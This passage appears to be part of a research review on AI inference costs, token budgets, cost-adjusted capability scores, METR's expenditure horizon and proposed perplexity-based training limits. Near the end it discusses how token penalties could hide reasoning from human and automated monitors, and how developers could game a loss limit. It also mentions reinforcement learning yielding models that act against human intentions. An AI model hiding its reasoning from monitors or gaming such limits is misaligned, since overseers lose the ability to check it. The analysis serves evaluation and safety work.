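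Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, from March 2025, put the fall in price at between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 5-fold to 10-fold for models that offered the best combinations of price and score between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute part of the difference to the unit, because Epoch AI used the price per token and they used the cost of running the whole benchmark. Newer models often cost less per token but generate more tokens. For SWE-bench Verified, their 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall per year to a rise of 47%, so the data don't show whether software engineering became cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, used measured costs per task and calculated a 30-fold fall in a year.

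Buyers who moved to models that reason for longer have benefited less from falling token prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the quality-adjusted price per token was falling, but did not find a continuing fall in the price per completed task. Reasoning models had increased token use faster than token prices fell.

### Why the best scores still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. This is compatible with rapidly falling prices, as an invented example shows. Suppose the cost of every score falls tenfold in a year:

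| Score | Cost per question, year 1 | Cost per question, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 | $0.10 |
| 70% | $10 | $1 |
| 80% | $100 | $10 |

Suppose developers spend $1 per question in the first year and $10 in the second, and the best published score rises from 60% to 80%. In the second year, $1 per question is enough for 70%, and $0.10 is enough for 60%. Half of the 20-point improvement therefore comes from cheaper computation or better models, and the other half from spending more.

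The estimate of one half comes from comparing a regression of benchmark scores on time with a regression on both time and cost. For the models with the best combinations of price and score, adding cost to the regression reduced the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond from 1.30 to 0.68 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It reduced the improvement by only 15% on a set of AIME-style problems and 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

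The result also depends on which models the regression includes. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven models that had set a record on GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the regression did not change the estimated yearly improvement. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost when both rise together. The estimate of one half is therefore plausible for GPQA Diamond, but it describes a correlation on one benchmark and shouldn't be used to discount AI progress in general.

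### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and controls its input at each step. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Exgentic's $22,000 test of agent configurations found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. According to the article, the scaffold is a major cause, and even small changes to it can multiply costs by ten.

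Higher spending often brings no gain in accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 40% accuracy for $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold and 42% for $171 with GPT-5 in another. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so this comparison cannot show which caused the difference. Both also vary in the coding-agent comparison in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cost over $4 per task and the Composer 2.5 model in Cursor's command-line tool cost under 50 cents. Cost per task depends on both the model and the scaffold, so an evaluator comparing models has to keep the scaffold the same.

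### What the bill leaves out

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year, because that price also covers retries, checking and human approval. Published costs for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, support the point about checking. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running an o1-based agent on PaperBench at about $8,000. Grading the results costs another $1,320 with o3-mini as the judge, but would cost about $16,600 with o1, about twice as much as running the agent.

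Agents can also use computation that never appears as tokens. In MLE-bench, they train machine-learning models for 75 competitions, with 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. Processor time accounts for about $2,700 of the roughly $5,500 total cost, so a token count would miss about half of it. A token count would also miss part of the cost of any research agent that runs its own experiments.

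Repeating runs multiplies the cost of an evaluation. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000. Errors in the test environment occurred in around 40% of runs on two of its benchmarks. Evaluators have to decide whether to include these runs in a model's cost, because a user would pay for them but they reveal little about the model.

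Testing on fewer tasks saves less computation with agents than with simple questions. Researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of question-answering tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the article reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Independent groups may therefore be unable to afford the repeated runs needed for reliable results.

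### What leaderboards report, and what a standard would fix

Current leaderboards differ in how they count cost. As of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* reports a cost per task that includes fresh input, cached input, reasoning and answers, each at its own price. It averages this cost over ten evaluations, using the same weights as its main index, and plots the index against cost, time and output tokens. Because the cost is per task attempted, a model that fails after short attempts looks cheap unless readers also check its score. Costs are also hard to compare over time because the evaluations change. Version 4.3 of the index, released three days after version 4.2, replaced one evaluation and upgraded another.

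ARC Prize plots scores on its ARC-AGI puzzles against cost per task. The need for this became obvious in December 2024, when a high-computation version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents that no other agent beats on both. By April 2026 it had 26,597 runs, but its maintainers had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

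A common standard would need to settle the unit first. It would probably be most useful to publish separate token counts for fresh input, cached input, reasoning and answers, along with elapsed time and the number of parallel attempts. Anyone could then recalculate the cost at other prices. Gundlach and colleagues could estimate costs for old runs only because Epoch AI had published the token counts for those runs, and they had to leave out runs with no exact model version listed. Dollar figures would need the price date and provider, and agent results would need the scaffold version.

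The standard would also have to state when a run stops. In the earlier example of 100 problems with evenly spread difficulty, making nine attempts at every problem cost more than three times as much as stopping work on each problem once it was solved, even though the model, the prices and the pass rate were the same.

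## How much does the permitted budget change a measured score?

Raising the token limit above its usual level can add more than ten percentage points to a model's score or almost nothing, depending on the benchmark. The most detailed evidence comes from a June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, which covered 12 models and seven benchmarks.

### How the study worked

The main experiment tested three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models attempted tasks from FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The researchers added results that AISI already had from two cybersecurity benchmarks: 71 short tasks, which ten models attempted, and The Last Ones, a single 32-step exercise, which five models attempted. Each model made five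 runs per task on the cybersecurity benchmarks and ten in the main experiment, five with feedback on its answers and five without.

The limits ranged from 5 million tokens per run on HLE to 100 million on The Last Ones, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

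Every point on a curve comes from the same long runs. METR warns that this gives the same results as separate runs at each limit only if a model behaves the same way whatever limit it expects. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might work faster, so the curves could understate performance at small budgets.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

McFadyen and colleagues estimated a typical limit for each benchmark from published evaluations. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase from the typical limit to the tested one.

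| Benchmark | Typical limit, tokens | Tested limit, tokens | Gain in points, with spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

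The gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because the tested limit is only 1.4 times the typical one. Per tenfold increase in the limit, scores rose faster on Terminal-Bench than on HLE. The typical limit is also generous, since it corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest time the public leaderboard allows for any task, while the median task gets 15 minutes. In a July 2026 follow-up, AISI reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

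On FrontierMath and HLE, the spread is nearly as large as the average gain. Because these curves cannot fall, at least one model must have gained about 20 points on each. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so a few of them could account for much of its average gain.

Part of the HLE gain comes from resubmitting answers, which most published evaluations don't allow. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The typical HLE limit also counts only output tokens, while the study counted input too, and this difference makes the starting point look lower than it should. Published scores are difficult to compare with in general, because 42 of the 61 sources the researchers checked gave no token limit.

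A larger budget can lower a score if the agent doesn't know enough to use it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the time limit and the information agents received on an astronomy task, estimating redshifts. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With no extra information, more time lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents went further with a wrong approach. With a description of the interface, more time raised the average score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run matched the reference score, and more time made no difference.

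### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having reached a plateau if its slope at the tested limit is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate the slope from the last doubling:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A curve is therefore flat if the last doubling adds less than about 0.3 points.

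| Benchmark | Models still improving at the tested limit |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | All six |
| Short cyber tasks | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | Most newer models, but not the two oldest |
| HLE | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, Opus 4.6 only with it |
| HealthBench | None |

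A single run can decide whether the rule counts a curve as flat. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs per condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4. This sensitivity may explain the irregular pattern on that benchmark. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, any late success makes a curve count as rising.

A flat curve also doesn't prove that extra tokens are useless. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A higher limit would not have changed those runs, but different software might have kept the model searching. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets retrospectively to completed cybersecurity runs. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score on one benchmark hardly changed with the budget, but its runs had a low limit from the start, so they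 don't measure the effect of a high one.

Other definitions of a plateau give different answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses the smallest budget at which a model reaches 95% of its accuracy with an unlimited budget and stays there. The model in that study needed 256 tokens on two sets of routine mathematics problems, but its accuracy on the AIME never stabilised. If the score at 10 million tokens stood in for accuracy with an unlimited budget, Terminal-Bench would pass this test at 7.3 million tokens, where models had 98% of that score, although all six were still improving under the slope rule.

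Evaluators can also choose a token limit by cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* plotted the cost per success against the limit. The cost falls as more runs succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying solutions, but it can be too low for someone testing what a model can do, because the model may still solve harder tasks with more tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

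### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which they call unlocking a task.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on unlocked tasks.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that successful runs use on unlocked tasks.

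They then estimated how each changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | −32% (not significant) |
| Short cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
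| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| HLE | +19 points | +22 points | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point (not significant) | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

The researchers conclude that newer models improve mainly in reach and reliability. Reach improved significantly on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. But the efficiency gains were sizeable where they occurred, and a fourfold reduction in tokens is hard to compare with a 49-point gain in reach. On the 27 short cyber tasks that every model unlocked, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

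Measured reach also depends on reliability. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will succeed at least twice in five runs only 8% of the time, while one with a 40% chance will do so 66% of the time. If two successes count as solving the task, the second model would usually appear able to solve a task that the first could not, though the first could sometimes solve it and the second is only more reliable.

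AISI's follow-up states that newer models gain more from extra computation. In the June study, newer models clearly gained more per tenfold increase in tokens on the short cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, once they had begun to succeed. Release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It did find that the largest useful budget grew over time, although performance eventually levelled off for models of every period.

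### Feedback and separate attempts

The next table shows how much models gained after their first submission, with and without being told whether each answer was correct. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeds.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | One run → ten shorter runs |
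|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% → 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% → 65.3% |

Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, models took 12 or 13 submissions to make 90% of their total gain, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

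Splitting the budget helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs overtook a single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE. On the other three benchmarks, this happened only at several million tokens or more. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting.

Grading errors could inflate these gains, since ten runs give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues rule this out convincingly for HLE, where stronger models found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones. Their argument is weaker for HealthBench, where they say the errors cancel out because scores are too high about as often as they are too low. Taking the best of ten runs favours the scores that are too high, so the errors don't cancel. With errors as large as they measured, a response worth 0.30 would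 pass the study's threshold of 0.38 about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such responses would pass 99% of the time. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but they may still explain part of the 28-point gain.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's follow-up estimated 80% horizons on the short cyber tasks at several token limits. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

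The token limit also changes how fast models seem to improve. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, using the lower limit and a longer period. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

AISI attributes the effect to longer tasks needing more tokens, so that a fixed limit cuts them off first. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a person would take. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

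Token limits can't be the only constraint. With those exponents, a 20-fold larger budget should cover tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. AISI's own examples don't fit the exponents either. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week's work takes billions, but with an exponent of 1, if a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, a 40-hour week would take only 12 million. The fit may also be too steep, because fewer models solve the longest tasks, so there are fewer successful runs in which to find one that used few tokens.

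Even at a fixed budget, increasing a time horizon by the same factor need not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

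AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of this could be due to chance, as with the reversals between effort levels.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

In July, AISI said that it was working on ways to forecast high-budget scores and that more papers would follow. Its blog listed no forecasting tool by 26 October 2026, but *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by a partly overlapping team (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues), addresses the problem. They find that the tokens needed to solve a given task vary little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. Each task's curve therefore rises fairly abruptly, and the smooth benchmark curve comes from averaging tasks that need different amounts. This also explains why repeated short runs are a poor substitute for a long one. If a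 task reliably needs about 10 million tokens, runs of 1 million will nearly always fail.

Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. But ranking two generations is easier than predicting their final scores, and they found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve.

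*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict research agents' progress from the first 5–20% of a single run's budget. None did better than assuming the score would stay the same, because progress came in sudden steps after long flat stretches. Several runs of the same task together gave a useful indication of which tasks had room for improvement.

Predictions are more accurate for shorter reasoning problems. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models how the chances of finishing with a right or wrong answer change as a response gets longer. Across 60 combinations of token budget and k, its predictions of average pass@k were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 when the model didn't include the effect of tokens.

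Evaluators can also save money without forecasting scores at a higher budget. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run once a classifier trained on other agents' runs can predict the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs and saved roughly 30% of the tokens, while changing each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. A new model that recovers late from apparent failure could lose more points, because the agents used to train the classifier may not have done so. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating tasks once the estimate is precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57–97% of planned runs. That could make long runs more affordable, but evaluators would still need some to find out what a model can do with 50 million tokens.

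## Should a capability score be adjusted for cost?

A larger computation budget can raise a model's score without any change in the model, so some researchers want evaluators to penalise scores for the computation used. This makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but much less for someone assessing danger, because a well-funded attacker may not care about the cost.

### Reasons to charge for computation

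A leaderboard that ignores cost can reward whoever retries most. METR's note on metrics quotes this argument from *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues. They point to AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved almost no problems with a single attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. When an agent can easily check its answers, they write, there is "seemingly no limit" to the amount of computation that can improve accuracy.

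Those extra solutions are a real gain for a user who can test the programs. The problem is crediting a new agent's design for a gain that plain repetition would also have produced. Ord recommends plotting the results of brute-force repetition alongside the new agent's, which would reveal this without deducting anything from either score.

Unequal budgets can also hide progress. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini at high effort reached roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath in April 2025, using about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. A table of accuracy alone would show a tie, although the cost had fallen to about a third. The cost fell less than the token count because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. Here too, comparing the models at the same cost would show the improvement without a combined score.

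The third argument is that users pay for waste. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 achieves similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average. An accuracy score doesn't reflect that reduction, while a cost-adjusted score does. But if the adjusted score rises, a reader can't tell whether the model became more accurate or just cheaper. A buyer would learn more from separate figures for accuracy and cost.

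### What a well-funded attacker could do

Suppose a model can find an exploitable flaw in 5% of programs at a cost of $10 per program, in 20% at $1,000, and in 50% at $100,000. The table applies the subtraction method, which divides the cost per program by the value of a success, subtracts the result from the success rate, and reports the highest score.

| User | Value of finding a flaw | Best spending per program | Adjusted score |
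|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $5,000 | $10 | 4.8% |
| Small company, after prices fall tenfold | $5,000 | $100 | 18% |
| Hostile government | $10 million | $100,000 | 49% |

An assessor who published the first figure would badly understate what the government could do. Using the government's valuation fixes this, but then the adjustment only lowers the score from 50% to 49%. Cost still matters for safety, because few attackers can spend $100,000 per program. The assessor can show this by stating the price next to the success rate.

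When prices fall, as in the second row, the small company's adjusted score nearly quadruples although the model has not changed. By some estimates, prices fall about that much in a year, so a safety decision based on today's adjusted score could soon be out of date.

### The value of a correct answer

Any adjustment also needs an exchange rate between correct answers and money, and that rate may not be constant even for one user. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. It suggests the scale −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This counts the "nines" of reliability, so 90% scores 1 and 99% scores 2. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is worth about eight times as much as going from 40% to 45%. A user who needs high reliability would stop spending too early if they relied on a score that values every percentage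 point equally.

Users have good reason to adjust scores with their own rate for trading capability against cost, because every purchase involves that judgement anyway and a formula at least makes it visible. The same argument is used to defend adjusting published scores, but it is a weak reason for an evaluator to build one rate into them.

### Does training for brevity do harm?

A published score also gives developers a target, so a score that penalises token use gives them a reason to train models to write less. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic substantially reduced the verbosity of Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which shows that developers can do this. Epoch AI counts the reduction as a saving but doesn't examine its effect on accuracy or readability. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 matched the accuracy of the earlier o4-mini with far fewer tokens, but the two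 models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for brevity.

People can supervise a model by reading its reasoning, but a penalty on tokens may make this harder. The penalty rewards the model for leaving out anything it doesn't need to write down, which may include steps that a person or a monitoring program needs in order to follow the reasoning. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A model that does this well can write less without losing accuracy, but it shows less of how it reached its answer.

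This risk is plausible. To measure it, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a token penalty and one without, then compare their accuracy on hard problems and how often a monitor detects planted misbehaviour in their reasoning. Until someone has run this comparison for a given model, a cost-adjusted score is safer as a guide for buyers than as a training target.

### Publishing the whole curve

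In the ICML talk, Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against computation, which avoids having to choose between adjusted and unadjusted scores. A buyer can calculate an adjusted score from the curve, and an assessor can look at performance at the highest level of computation tested. If only the adjusted score is reported, readers can't reconstruct the curve.

Brown also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. To decide what is realistic, an evaluator could name the most capable attacker the framework is meant to cover, estimate that attacker's budget, and test up to it. Thresholds could also include a price. If a capability costs $1 million per success today and costs fall tenfold a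 year, it will cost $10,000 in two years, which gives the developer time to prepare safeguards.

Curves are expensive to produce and also require choices, such as whether to give every task the same budget or give harder tasks more. METR adds that agents and people should ideally know their budget and the scoring rule in advance.

A fixed limit can still be useful within this approach. If every model solves nearly everything at a high budget, a lower budget separates them better. METR quotes AISI as saying that without its 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

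### The expenditure horizon

Human labour offers a less arbitrary exchange rate, because it has a market price. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure based on it, called the expenditure horizon. It is the largest equal budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money.

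The definition assumes that agents start well and then fall behind. METR cites two benchmarks of AI research, RE-Bench and PaperBench, on which agents beat people at small budgets and lose to them at large ones. METR also suggests why an agent that beats a person for $1,000 might not achieve twice the gain if run twice. Agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so once an agent has found those, a second run adds little, while a person can go on to find others.

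METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set performance level as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. A language model's estimates of the effort behind all the recent contributions came to 10 hours per 1%. METR multiplied these estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' figures for those six, which gives 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

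Only six contributions support the correction, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That range alone means the human cost could be from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. METR also left out what the two contributors spent on processors, but this makes little difference. They spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on 25 records between them, or around $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour for each of the six contributions they described.

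### What the agents achieved on NanoGPT

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from the March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including processor time, and the agents had 32 H100s for their experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared in the repeats, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% improvement.

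The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. For example, GPT-5.5 saved about 0.5% by no longer updating parts of the network once training had nearly reached the target. The maintainer rejected this as brittle, but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would make the agents much cheaper but hardly change their horizons. An agent that never gets past a 1.5% improvement has a horizon of at most $3,750, the human price of that improvement, however cheaply it gets there. The expenditure horizon therefore mostly reflects where the agent stops improving, and is a poor measure of waste.

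METR describes another measure that does include waste, the cost saving. This is what a person would charge for the agent's result minus what the agent spent, calculated at the budget where the difference is largest. If a person would charge $3,750 to reach 1.5%, an agent that reaches it for $100 saves $3,650, and one that needs $3,000 saves $750. METR considers the saving closer to the agent's economic value, but the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

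The result also depends on the chosen problem. Agents had already contributed to the record from which METR started, so the improvements easiest for an agent may already have been made. But a developer may have trained its model on this contest, which would inflate the model's result. The measure covers only agents working alone, although a person with an agent may do better than either alone. It also requires fairly steady progress, because rare breakthroughs make both curves hard to estimate.

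METR concludes that autonomous agents had so far made little difference to NanoGPT, where people had put in work worth about $250,000. The Decoder points out that the models METR tested did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. If an agent beats people at every budget, their curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. An evaluator can still compare the cost of getting the same result from the agent and from a person.

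### Do agents cost 3% as much as people?

An analysis of METR's published time-horizon data is much more favourable to agents. It looked at each model's successes on tasks about as long as that model's 50% time horizon. Computation for current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share had not risen as models improved. Time horizons also grew almost as fast when the analysis counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human price.

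The 3% covers only successful attempts. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost about the same, each success costs 6% of the human price. Someone also has to check the work. If checking each attempt costs 10% of the human price, the total rises to 26% per success. METR mentions that GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has measures that include expert review and human rework.

On NanoGPT, by contrast, a $10,000 run that ends with a 1.5% improvement costs nearly three times the human price. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of work. The 3% figure is for tasks within a model's abilities, while NanoGPT tests how far an agent can improve something experts have already worked on for two years.

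Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether the cost of long outputs will remain a burden. Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, but long outputs cost money at every use, so Ord expects a lasting economic burden. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but it does not expect the burden to last, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year.

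Ord also saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier agents was rising exponentially. Ord calculated this cost by dividing the budget at which a model's time horizon stopped growing by the length of that horizon. But according to the analysis behind the 3% figure, that budget also has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5's median cost for completing tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, while Ord's method gives a budget of over $10 per task for a horizon of that length. This is a strong objection to the hourly figures, but it doesn't refute Ord's other point, since a capability is usually most expensive when it first appears.

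Epoch AI says its estimate may be too optimistic. Developers often cut costs by training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Prices for real work may therefore fall more slowly than estimated, which would keep a cost-adjusted score useful to buyers for longer.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

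In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure that leaves out inference-time computation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The natural logarithm of its perplexity, 0.69, is its log-perplexity, also called its loss. Lower values of both measures are better.

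Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from progress at this stage. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

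Perplexity has advantages for this purpose, because an evaluator doesn't have to choose a token budget and the measure can reveal changes early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast.

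Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it misses what happens after pretraining. The table shows the examples given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

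| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

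Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so obvious, but might miss subtler versions.

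Even figures reported honestly are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total log-perplexity of 70 on the same passage. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens averages 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 140 averages 0.50, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

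The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

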